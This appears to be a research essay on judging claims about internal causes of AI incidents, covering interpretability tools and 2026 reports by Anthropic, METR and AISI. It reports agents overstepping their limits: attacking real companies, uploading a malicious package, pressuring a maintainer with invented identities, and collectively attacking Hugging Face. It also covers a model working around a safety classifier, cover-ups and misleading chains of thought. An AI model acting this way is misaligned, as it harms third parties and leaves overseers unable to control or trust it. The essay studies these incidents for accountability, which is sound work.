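# Grading the evidence for internal causes of AI incidents: methods from epidemiology, accident investigation and intelligence analysis

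## What does a report claim when it names an internal cause?

An AI incident is an event in which the use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. Many incidents now involve agents, which are language models connected to tools such as a browser or a command line so they can carry out tasks. An agent might delete the wrong files or overstep its instructions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods from the study of human error in aviation to explain such incidents. It sorts possible causes into system factors (such as training data or the developer's standing instructions), contextual factors (such as a web page containing malicious text) and cognitive errors, which are breakdowns in how the agent observes, understands, decides and acts. Cognitive errors are the most immediate of these causes, but activity logs record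 only their outward effects.

Interpretability researchers try to study AI models from the inside by measuring and altering the numbers a model computes between input and output. Some developers now include such measurements in their accounts of misbehaviour. Such an account may name an internal cause, meaning a state, component or learned disposition of the model that the author says produced the behaviour, as distinct from the prompt, the tools or the environment. There is no common standard for how sure the author must be before naming an internal cause, or for how to word the claim.

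### One sentence, five claims

Suppose an agent makes a mistake on a server and then deletes the logs that recorded it. The incident report contains the sentence "the model deleted the logs because a concealment feature was active". (Both the case and the sentence are invented.) A feature is a direction or pattern in a model's internal numbers that researchers associate with a concept. The sentence reads as a single statement, but its author has committed to five:

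1. The feature exists, as part of the model and not as a by-product of the tool that found it.
2. It means concealment, and not something nearby such as deletion, privacy or file permissions.
3. It was active when the model deleted the logs.
4. Its activity changed what the model did.
5. Without it, the logs would have survived.

The last two claims are easy to confuse. Suppose the agent deletes the logs in 95 runs out of 100 when nobody interferes, and in 80 out of 100 when researchers remove the feature. The feature makes deletion more likely. But in most of the runs that ended in deletion, the agent would probably have deleted the logs without the feature too, so it would be misleading to say that it deleted them because of the feature.

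### Where the evidence comes from

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, recomputes them layer by layer, and turns the result into its next word. Researchers call the intermediate numbers activations. Recording them is trivial, as *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) points out, but nobody can read them like a sentence. Mechanistic evidence is evidence that researchers get by measuring or changing a model's activations or its weights, the numbers that training has fixed.

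The simplest instrument is a probe, a small classifier. Researchers collect activations from examples they have already labelled (honest and deceptive answers, for instance), fit the classifier to tell the groups apart, and apply it to new activations. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), probes began as a way to find out what information a model's internal states contain, and developers later adapted them into safety monitors. A working probe shows that the information is present, but not that the rest of the model's computation uses it. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), Tiwari, Davis and colleagues took a probe for true and false statements in a model with nine billion parameters, broke it down into features, and removed different groups of them while the model answered under instructions to deceive. Removing features that mattered to both the probe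 and the model's output flipped up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. These percentages come from one model giving one-word answers and will not carry over to an agent on a server, but a monitor that reports "concealment" could also be detecting features that matter only to the probe.

It can also be unclear what a probe detects. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) discusses "truth" probes fit only on examples where the model is supposed to answer truthfully. In these examples the true answer is always the one the task prescribes, so the data equally support calling the result a prescribed-answer probe. A concealment probe would have the same ambiguity if every concealment example in its training set also involved deleting something.

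The word "feature" in an incident report usually points to a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that researchers train on the first one's activations. It rewrites each activation vector x as a sum of learned directions,

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ,

in which nearly all the coefficients z are zero at any one moment. Each direction d is a candidate feature, and its coefficient gives the strength of its activity. A person or another language model then looks at the passages where the coefficient is high and writes a label. "A concealment feature was active" therefore means, in the ordinary case, that one coefficient was above zero on certain words and that somebody had earlier written "concealment" next to it.

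A feature can have a convincing label even when parts of the autoencoder that produced it were never trained, so the label alone is a weak reason to trust the feature. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on real language models with versions in which some parts stayed at random values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained ones. The paper also tested autoencoders on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of its two set-ups, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, while still accounting for about 71% of the variance in the data.

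The same feature also does not reliably appear in a second training run. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that training runs of one autoencoder that differ only in their random starting point share about 30% of their features. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested in image models whether removing a feature has nearly the same effect as removing its closest match from a second run. It did for between 12% and 70% of pairs, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the autoencoder. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that features that do not recur individually still span, as a group, regions of activation space that do recur. An author could then defend the existence claim for the region but not for the single direction.

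A newer family of tools puts activations into words. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic trained two copies of a model together, one to describe an activation in text and the other to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The rebuilt activations captured 60–80% of the variance. The descriptions also contained false statements about the input text, at a substantial rate that stayed roughly flat through training. A reader can catch these errors by checking the transcript, but in a plain-language companion piece, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic warns that claims about the model's internal reasoning could be false in the same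 way and are harder to check. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that on some tasks the descriptions add nothing to what the describing model could have inferred from the input text.

One case in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' paper resembles the case of the deleted logs. The researchers gave a model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a tool for running code that they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions of its activations referred to deception, which an investigator reading quickly could report as the internal cause. But these references appeared only at the word where the model gave its answer, so the researchers took them as a sign that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. A separate method, which estimates how strongly each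 feature contributes to an output, suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and that this earlier result outweighed the tool's.

All of these tools let researchers observe internal states. To find out what a state does, researchers must intervene by deliberately changing it and seeing whether behaviour changes. Three kinds of intervention are common.

In ablation, researchers subtract a feature's contribution from the model's activations and let the model continue running. Munigety did this in GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied model, on sentences like "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", where the right continuation is "Anna". Removing features that responded to particular names lowered the model's preference for those names, so the features contributed to that preference. But the model still got 98% of the test sentences right with fifteen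 of these features removed at once.

In activation patching, researchers run two prompts that differ in one respect, copy an activation from the first run into the second, and check whether the second run then gives the first run's answer. In the same experiment, Munigety copied the output of a single component in one of the later layers and recovered the whole difference between the two runs.

Researchers can also steer a model by pushing its activations along a chosen direction and watching the output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a model that almost always answered with an even number when its instructions hinted that even numbers earned a reward, although the user had asked for an odd one. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation, converted the edit into a direction and added it at that one spot. The model then gave odd numbers far more often. This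 shows that the direction can change behaviour, but not how much the internal state contributed to the model's answers without steering.

### What the model writes about itself

Many models write out a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before they answer. If the agent had written "I will remove these so that nobody notices" there, this would be useful evidence about the cause of the deletion, but it would not settle the question, although most readers would think it did. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation in which an agent's chain of thought contained its plan to cheat by skipping tests. But a chain of thought is an output of the model, as the deletion is, and it need not match the computation behind the deletion. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) refers to a growing body of work in which models leave the true causes of their decisions out of their reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures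 for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists three ways this mismatch can arise: the model may rationalise after the fact, the text may serve as scaffolding for a computation it does not describe, or it may carry information in a hidden code. According to the same paper, no leading developer publishes a set of tests that covers all three.

In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models factual questions with and without a hint from a supposed authority. A monitor that read the reasoning and answers correctly identified the cases where the hint had changed the answer, although a rule that used only the final answer did equally well. Seven mechanistic analyses failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change, but the researchers caution that this does not prove there was none. An investigator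 can therefore have good grounds for saying that something influenced a model without being able to name an internal cause.

### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply these levels to interpretability, with refusal as the running example. A model refuses when it declines a harmful request, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets it to comply. Here, h denotes the activations at some layer and y denotes whether the model refuses.

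| Level | Question | What a positive result licenses | What it does not license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go together with refusal? Is p(y given h) different from p(y)? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | The layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | If researchers set h to a new value, does the rate of refusal change? | Changing this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or it will hold for new jailbreaks |
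| Counterfactual | For one prompt that jailbroke the model, which change to h would have made it refuse? | On this run, that change would have caused refusal | The same holds for other prompts |

Evidence at one level is not enough to support a claim at the next. In the sentence about the logs, "was active" is an association, "changed what the model did" needs an intervention, and "the logs would have survived" is a counterfactual. The label "concealment" is harder to assign to a level, because Joshi and colleagues hold that neither a good written description nor a successful intervention can settle exactly what a feature means. They also separate sufficiency from necessity. A patching experiment may find a component that is enough to shift the behaviour, even though other routes through the model could produce the same behaviour without it. This is roughly what happened with Munigety's fifteen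 name features.

Some researchers think this asks too much. Nanda and colleagues would judge a method by whether it succeeds on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is weak evidence about the next situation unless it rules out other internal explanations that would have passed the same test. Nanda and colleagues' pragmatic view seems right for a developer who wants the deletions to stop, because a steering direction that stops them is worth having whatever it represents. But that view does much less to justify writing "because" in an incident report.

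### One incident, and how sure

Most intervention results are averages over many prompts. They support general causation, the claim that a factor tends to produce a kind of behaviour across many cases. An incident report needs singular causation, the claim that the factor produced the behaviour this time. Tiwari and colleagues flipped 27% of a model's answers, but an investigator cannot tell from that average alone whether some new answer would flip. A feature that hardly ever matters may also have caused the behaviour in one unusual run. Joshi and colleagues argue that one must specify what stays fixed while the feature changes before saying what would have happened in that run. For an agent, that might include its earlier steps, the replies from its tools and the random draws used to pick its words.

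An author's confidence in a cause has two parts, the probability they assign to it and the quality of the evidence behind that probability. Two investigators might both put the chance that the feature caused the deletion at 70%, one from a single probe reading and a general sense of how such models behave, the other after restarting the model several hundred times from just before the deletion, with and without the feature. One more experiment could easily move the first investigator's estimate to 30% while hardly changing the second's. Existing labels blur this distinction. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme for classifying AI failures in which each annotation is marked "known" or "potential", and a reader cannot tell whether a "potential" cause is improbable or has simply not been investigated.

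Li and colleagues propose assessing the quality of a claim's basis by marking each link in the claim as supported, unsupported or assumed. These marks determine whether the conclusion stands, stands conditionally or does not stand. The scheme doesn't assign probabilities, but the probability that a whole chain holds falls with each uncertain link. A reader who gives each of the five claims about the logs a 90% chance of being true, provided the ones before it are true, should give the whole sentence a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

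Four older traditions each address part of this question. For general causation, the medical statistician Austin Bradford Hill set out viewpoints in 1965 to help epidemiologists decide when an association in a population is best interpreted as cause and effect. Panels that write medical guidelines use a system called GRADE to assess the quality of the evidence, rating how far one can trust a body of studies about a stated effect. Accident investigators developed the probable-cause finding for singular causation, where they must explain one accident that can't be rerun. Intelligence analysts developed probability language to address wording, so that readers take "likely" to mean the same odds as the analyst who wrote it.

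## How do recent AI incident reports state causes and confidence?

In the summer of 2026, AI agents attacked real companies and software projects during tests of the agents' hacking skills. The organisations that ran or investigated these tests published accounts of what had happened and why. Each chose its own methods and terms for expressing confidence.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), posted on 30 July, covers three incidents found in a search of 141,006 test runs. In these tests, an agent must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of data, often called a flag. Each model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to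 PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's systems and stopped once it recognised that the company was real.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (26 August 2026) examines a larger attack. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study agents that OpenAI had been running on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. About 1,200 of these agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

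The *Incident Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), also from August, covers 122 test runs. In 10 of them, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it.

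### What did the models take to be real?

In July Anthropic judged its incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools. An alignment failure would mean that the model itself was disposed to act against its developers' intentions. Anthropic reasoned that the models had read that they had no internet access, and so believed the real systems they found were part of the exercise. It hedged the classification by noting that the line between the two kinds of failure is not perfectly sharp. It was much less guarded in saying that the models held this belief, although the classification depended on it. The main evidence was the models' chains of thought, which regularly described the internet as a simulation.

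Some facts in the July post already fitted this diagnosis badly. Early in its run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and not okay. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems it reached showed a date in 2026. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on.

On 9 September Anthropic revised the diagnosis. It now attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning, meaning the models read evidence selectively in ways that justified what they were doing, and to recklessness, a propensity to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Both are dispositions of the model and therefore internal causes. Anthropic added that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" when its only evidence was what Claude had said it believed. It said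 it made this mistake because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

The revision was based on new experiments with the old transcripts. In one, researchers took each tool output that Mythos 5 had received during the incident and showed it, without context, to a fresh copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly interpreted the evidence that way in about 1% of its actions. This weakens an obvious rival explanation for the incident, that the model was unable to tell a real system from a simulated one. The comparison is imperfect because the copies were answering a direct question, while the original was working on a task. However, the original described the outputs as part of the simulation in 72% of its actions, so the 1% figure does not simply reflect silence on the question.

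Other experiments used replays, in which researchers restart a model from a chosen point in the transcript and let it continue, usually many times. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to uploading the package, after editing the preceding text to make the internet look more real or more fake. With the more realistic evidence, the share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it acted outside its sandbox, the sealed test environment, stayed at about 45%. If the model had acted this way because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made it do so less often.

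Part of the July account still holds, though. When the researchers added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica, the model stopped pursuing its original upload route in every replay, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. So what the model had read about its situation affected what it did, but only an unambiguous statement was enough to stop it. The model also stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder about the scope of the task was the last thing it had read, compared with 40% when three of its own turns came in between. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model continues partly because it has been continuing.

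Replays of the Opus 4.7 incident pointed to a different explanation. That model had said openly that its target was real, so the researchers tested two kinds of added evidence. A registration record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference, with the model engaging the target in 69% of replays without the record and 67% with it. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut the figure to 23%, and a firmer note in the user's turn cut it to zero. Anthropic concluded that the model's actions "appeared to hinge on" a belief that it had authorisation. The evidence supports this causal claim well, because the researchers varied the suspected factor and an alternative separately, and only the suspected factor had much effect. However, they inferred the belief from how the model responded to changes in what it read.

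In July, Anthropic said one of its grounds for cautious optimism was that its internal research model, the newest of the three involved, was the only one to stop after recognising a real target. It also warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison. In September, Anthropic replayed the transcript from the point of recognition and found that the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The original restraint was probably lucky, which the single transcript could not have shown. The recognition still mattered, since the rate fell to zero when researchers replaced the real company's name with an invented one.

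In August, AISI left the same question about belief open. It wrote that it could not "yet be certain" when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far the agent believed that it was in a fictional scenario, and it described its analysis so far as mixed. It did state the agent's goal, writing that the agent "fundamentally" acted as it did to complete its task. AISI's evidence at that stage was much like Anthropic's in July, mainly transcripts that software had scanned and people had read, but its caution has held up better than Anthropic's July account. AISI and Anthropic both published follow-ups in October, and according to Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

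### Was any of the evidence mechanistic?

Anthropic had already published mechanistic evidence about an earlier model in April, in the system card (the developer's report on its tests) for Claude Mythos Preview. Features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active during the model's cover-ups. This is only an observation, like "was active" in the sentence about the deleted logs. The card also covers experiments in which researchers inhibited representations of evaluation awareness, the internal states that go with recognising a test. These interventions can show how those representations affect behaviour, but they don't provide the missing causal evidence about concealment, because the researchers changed a different internal state.

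The September assessment contains only observations of internal states. Anthropic applied natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, to the Mythos 5 transcript. The model explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of these (19%) the descriptions indicated that the environment was real. A second tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word. The signal for words of doubt such as "probably" appeared at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, against 8.2% in matched text. Anthropic called these results "inconclusive on their own but weakly suggestive" that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state.

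That seems about right, and one of the findings may deserve even less weight. When Mythos 5 answered questions by insisting that its actions were harmless, the descriptions showed a stable sign of rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers, or 4%. One description read "building a justification for continuing". As Anthropic points out, the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated, so the description may just paraphrase the text. For the internal research model, the researchers also compared two groups of answers. They found a stable sign in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would not touch real targets but carried on anyway, and no reliable sign in answers in which it accepted that the targets were real and stopped. The comparison is useful, but the sign appeared in only 5% of the first group, so its absence from the second means little unless that group is large.

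The researchers tested what would change the models' behaviour by editing the transcript, and none of these experiments altered an activation. These edits can narrow down the internal explanation, as they did for Opus 4.7, but they can't show which state inside the model made the difference. The revised diagnosis therefore names internal causes but rests almost entirely on behavioural evidence.

This is a legitimate way to support a claim about a disposition, and Anthropic openly ranks its methods by how much it trusts them. It most trusts chains of thought and answers to follow-up questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It is less sure of replays and interpretability tools, because their results are sensitive to how researchers set them up. The history of the case casts doubt on this ranking. Chains of thought had led the company to the July diagnosis,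 and they also misled one of its automated monitors, which flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning.

### Naming a motive without access to the model

METR could not run replays of this kind because it could not query the main model involved. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of one internal research model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, encrypted and closed to its own researchers. METR's investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts with full chains of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

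On this basis METR wrote that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand how the benchmark's automated scorer worked. It had also considered several other motives, including a wish to steal answer keys. A motive is an internal cause, and the direct evidence for this one is what the agents wrote, a kind of evidence that had proved unreliable for Anthropic. But the agents' situation also supports METR's explanation. They had already worked out how to generate the flags, so answer keys would have gained them little. They had also read the benchmark's paper and wrongly concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained a flag, which worried them.

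The phrase is hard to interpret precisely. "Seemed" signals that METR inferred the motive from incomplete evidence, but not how likely the inference is to be right. "Primarily" could mean that most of the agents had this motive, or that each agent had several and this was the strongest. This ambiguity matters because a developer might respond differently if the 700 agents had different motives than if they all shared a single tendency.

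METR gave readers little idea of how probable its conclusions were, but it disclosed a lot about the quality of the evidence and analysis behind them. The transcripts were far too long for people to read, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and often had to defer to their results. These analysis agents made errors that took some time to spot, and they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators. Some of the logs were also unreliable. METR therefore said it was less confident in its understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

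OpenAI also limited what METR could publish. It could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work, and it allowed METR to print only thirty raw excerpts from the chains of thought. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also admitted that concern about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators in had influenced its judgement during drafting and editing, but it stood by its substantive findings.

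### Impossible tasks and the role of training

All three organisations also pointed to a cause outside the model, a task that the agent could not complete as intended. METR stated this most flatly, with none of the caution it applied to the motive. It cited an estimate that 30–40% of ExploitGym's targets are impossible to exploit in the prescribed way, and wrote that an impossible task "drives agents to explore widely for ways to cheat the scorer". In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. AISI saw good reason to think that near-impossible tasks encourage transgressive behaviour, but said this could not be the full explanation, since some agents behaved the same way when they had the instructions they needed.

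Anthropic tested whether permission to quit would have stopped the internal research model, which had begun attacking strangers after its assigned target shut down. Researchers replayed the incident with instructions that let the model end the task without penalty if its environment had failed. When the replays started at the point where the model discovered that the target was gone, it gave up within four turns every time. When they started later, with the model already debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of replays. The experiment shows that permission to quit would probably have prevented this attack, but not how the model would have behaved if the target had stayed up. A fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August, also suggests that being able to quit matters. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke its own target, tried to abort the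 task eight times, and attacked outside systems after a faulty harness had kept it from quitting.

Evidence of a cause outside the model does not have to weaken the case for one inside it. In July Anthropic placed the incidents nearer to one kind of failure than to another, as if more blame for the set-up meant less for the model. In September it called the configuration error the "proximate cause" and described the models' misaligned behaviour as a second failure that the error had exposed. It still believed that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents, but it no longer treated the configuration error as a reason to play down the internal cause.

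"Recklessness" is a weak explanation if it only means that the model did something reckless. It becomes informative if the model also behaves recklessly in other situations. Anthropic tested for this in simulated hacking exercises that could not be solved within the rules. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, two newer models. Something about Mythos 5 itself therefore made such actions more common, which is a claim of general causation. Anthropic warns against reading much into the absolute rates, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The results are further complicated because some models said the environments were simulated, and they were right.

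METR had agreed with OpenAI not to investigate how training produced the disposition. One researcher suggested that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took instructions from one another, but METR could not follow this up. Anthropic did investigate the role of training and found no single root cause. It examined reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a developer rewards a model for completing tasks. Milder forms of biased reasoning appeared in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in this stage and 2.0% late in it, so the rewards did not seem to be causing the habit.

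A second comparison gave a clearer result. Anthropic took a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's training and trained a branch from it with more tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded only accepting failure. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, the branch averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning and the final Mythos 5 about 4.1. Anthropic had dropped early versions of these tasks from Mythos 5's training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. It now says that dropping them "likely did contribute" to the model's unusual misalignment. This comparison is the closest to a controlled experiment of all the evidence about internal causes in these reports. But it measured behaviour in simulated scenarios, so it supports a claim about Mythos 5's general tendencies more directly than one about the PyPI upload.

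### The reports side by side

Anthropic investigated its own models in both of its reports, and an outside check by METR is under way. Their agreement gives METR access to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic employees to share confidential information. It lasts eight weeks initially and can be extended. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. AISI also planned for METR to review AISI's incident, and in August the two were still settling the review's scope.

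| Report | Main causal claim | Kind of evidence | Rivals considered | Confidence words | Limits of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 30 July | A misconfigured test led the models to treat real systems as simulated | Transcripts, mainly the models' stated reasoning | Alignment failure; a goal of the model's own | "We believe"; "closer to" | Full access to its own transcripts, but about a week from the start of the review to publication |
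| Anthropic, 9 September | Biased reasoning and recklessness, which a configuration error exposed | Transcripts, follow-up questions, replays with edited text, readings of activations, training comparisons | Sincere belief in a simulation; inability to recognise real systems; belief in authorisation | "We believe"; "weakly suggest"; "likely did contribute" | Access to models and training data; automated graders whose outputs people could not fully check; fourth incident studied only briefly |
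| METR, 26 August | Agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked | Transcripts and messages, largely analysed by AI agents | Stealing answer keys, among other motives | "Seemed primarily motivated by"; "cannot rule out" | Six days on site; no queries to the main model; training out of scope; redaction by OpenAI |
| AISI, August | The agent acted to complete its task; what it took to be real remains open | Transcripts, scanned by software and read by experts | Faulty task prompts; belief in a fictional scenario | "Fundamentally"; "cannot yet be certain" | Own test logs; models built by other companies |

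The table shows a rough link between evidence and wording, because Anthropic reserved its weakest phrase for its weakest evidence, the readings of activations. But none of the organisations tied its confidence words to a range of probabilities, and the words measure different things. "Weakly suggest" describes the strength of the evidence, so a reader can't tell whether Anthropic would put the probability that Mythos 5 privately registered the internet as real at 20% or 60%. "Likely did contribute" does express a probability, but not the size of the contribution. AISI's "cannot yet be certain" rules out only certainty, so it is consistent with a probability of 5% or 95%.

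## Which of Bradford Hill's nine viewpoints apply to a model's internals?

Epidemiologists often have to judge whether something causes a disease without running an experiment. They can't make people smoke for thirty years or breathe workshop dust, so they compare those who did with those who didn't. The two groups may also differ in some third factor that affects the disease, which epidemiologists call a confounder. Hill addressed this problem in *The Environment and Disease*, a talk he gave to occupational physicians in January 1965. For an association too clear-cut to attribute to chance, he set out nine viewpoints to consider before calling it causal.

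Hill left the philosophy of causation aside and said the decisive question for preventive medicine was whether changing the exposure would change how often the illness occurred. This is a question about general causation, and it carries over easily to AI, where we can ask whether changing an internal state would change how often the model misbehaves. Hill refused to lay down "hard-and-fast rules of evidence". He said that none of the nine viewpoints could prove or disprove causation, and that none was indispensable. He meant them to help people decide whether any other explanation was at least as likely as cause and effect.

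Neuroscientists have applied the viewpoints to causes inside a brain. According to *Claim causality with clarity*, Siddiqi and colleagues adapted them into six criteria for mapping brain functions, including specificity, dose-response and experimental manipulation. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* reframes all nine for claims that damage to part of the brain caused a symptom. Language models are easier to experiment on than brains, which changes how useful each viewpoint is.

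### Strength and consistency

Hill put strength of association first. Smokers died of lung cancer at nine to ten times the rate of non-smokers. For another factor to explain a ninefold difference entirely, it would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Hill thought a factor so closely tied to smoking would be easy to detect, and if nobody could find one, he felt entitled to dismiss the objection that it might exist. Coronary thrombosis was a harder case because smokers' death rate was at most double that of non-smokers, and lack of exercise or a different diet might plausibly account for that.

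In a language model, the text is nearly always a factor of this kind. Suppose cover-ups are nine times as common in runs where a concealment feature is active. The feature may only be responding to words about hiding things, which an agent that is hiding something tends to write. Such words could easily be nine times as common when the feature is active, because people chose its label by looking at the passages that activate it. An association strong enough to impress Hill is therefore much weaker evidence of a cause here. Anthropic faced this problem when it used features to scan Claude Mythos Preview's training transcripts for misconduct. It discarded groups of transcripts in which a feature had activated only because the model was reading about the concept or writing fiction about it.

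The number of features searched matters too. Anthropic's scan flagged a transcript when a feature's peak activity was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. If researchers check 100 independent features, each with a 1% chance of flagging an ordinary transcript, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Researchers who cite one alarming feature should report how many they examined.

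Strength is more useful as a measure of an intervention's effect, provided researchers also test random directions, because a hard enough push in any direction can disrupt a model. Tiwari and colleagues made this comparison by removing random features as well as the ones they suspected. Anthropic's experiments on evaluation awareness used control vectors built from innocuous pairs of sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about it leaving.

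A weak association between a feature and an incident does not rule the feature out as a cause. Hill pointed out that few people who carry the meningococcus fall ill with meningitis. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, explain such cases by treating each cause as one component of a set that is jointly sufficient for the disease. The strength of a cause's effect then depends on how common the other components are. If a concealment feature leads agents to delete logs only when they have permission to do so, its effect will look weak in a test where few agents have that permission and strong in one where they all do.

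Hill's second viewpoint, consistency, is whether different people have observed the association in different places, circumstances and times. The link between smoking and lung cancer had been found in 29 retrospective studies and 7 prospective ones. Hill gave more weight to similar results from different methods than to exact repetition. He illustrated the danger of exact repetition with a study that asked ulcer patients and hernia patients about recent domestic crises. Someone with a perforated ulcer has to go to hospital whatever is happening at home, but someone with a hernia can wait. The hernia patients in hospital will therefore seem to have calmer lives, however often researchers repeat the study. A probe trained on concealment examples that all involve deletion has the same kind of flaw, and rerunning it won't reveal it.

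A useful replication changes the instrument, the scenario or the team. Agreement between instruments is informative because they can disagree. For example, when Anthropic looked for signs that Mythos Preview recognised tests, its probe's results correlated only weakly with those of its activation verbalizer, a tool that describes activations in words.

Disagreement between results is harder to interpret, because it counts against a causal claim only if it is unexplained. Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues (2020) make this distinction in *Assessing causality in epidemiology*. In their invented data on tuberculosis, overcrowding multiplies the risk by 3.5 in one population and by 2 in another, because unmeasured factors combine with it differently. This difference does not undermine the causal claim in either population. Something similar can happen between versions of a model. Anthropic found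 that the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour. A feature could therefore cause misconduct in one version and have no effect in the next. It is reasonable to require different methods to agree about the same version, but not to require the same result in every version.

### Specificity and temporality

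Hill's example of specificity was a group of about a thousand nickel refiners in South Wales. Between 1929 and 1938, sixteen of them died of lung cancer, when national rates predicted one, and eleven died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, when the rates predicted less than one. Deaths from other cancers were about as common as expected, and all the excess deaths were among men who worked in the chemical processes. Hill thought this pattern was a strong argument for causation but warned against requiring it. Milk can spread scarlet fever, diphtheria and typhoid, so people who required a cause to produce only one disease would have been slow to recognize milk as a source of infection.

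Internal features often lack specificity, one of Bradford Hill's nine viewpoints. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, which is one reason researchers moved on to features learned by sparse autoencoders. These features can still be active in different situations that their labels do not distinguish. In one episode Anthropic studied, a safety classifier blocked Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script. As the model wrote out a workaround, a cluster of secrecy features became active, although the text did not mention concealment. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model considered the workaround legitimate, and Anthropic interpreted the features as tracking the circumvention of a check, not a belief that circumventing it was wrong.

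Shimonovich and colleagues suggest replacing specificity with negative controls, which are outcomes that the suspected cause can't produce but the confounder could. They imagine a study of alcohol and tuberculosis in which overcrowding contributes to both. Overcrowding can also spread head lice, which drinking does not cause. If drinkers still have more lice after the researchers adjust for overcrowding, the adjustment has probably failed, and the tuberculosis result is suspect.

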